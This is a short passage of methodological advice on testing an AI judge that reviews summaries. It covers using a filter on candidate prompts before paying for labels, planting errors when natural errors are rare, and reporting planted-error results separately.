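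The filter saves the most money when all the candidates fail it, because the office then learns that it needs a different approach before paying for any labels. It also helps the team fix obvious faults in the prompt without using up the test sample. When real errors are so rare that even 400 summaries contain only a few, planted errors may be the only affordable way to test whether the judge reacts to a particular mistake. The office should report results on planted errors separately, since judges can catch far more of them than natural errors.
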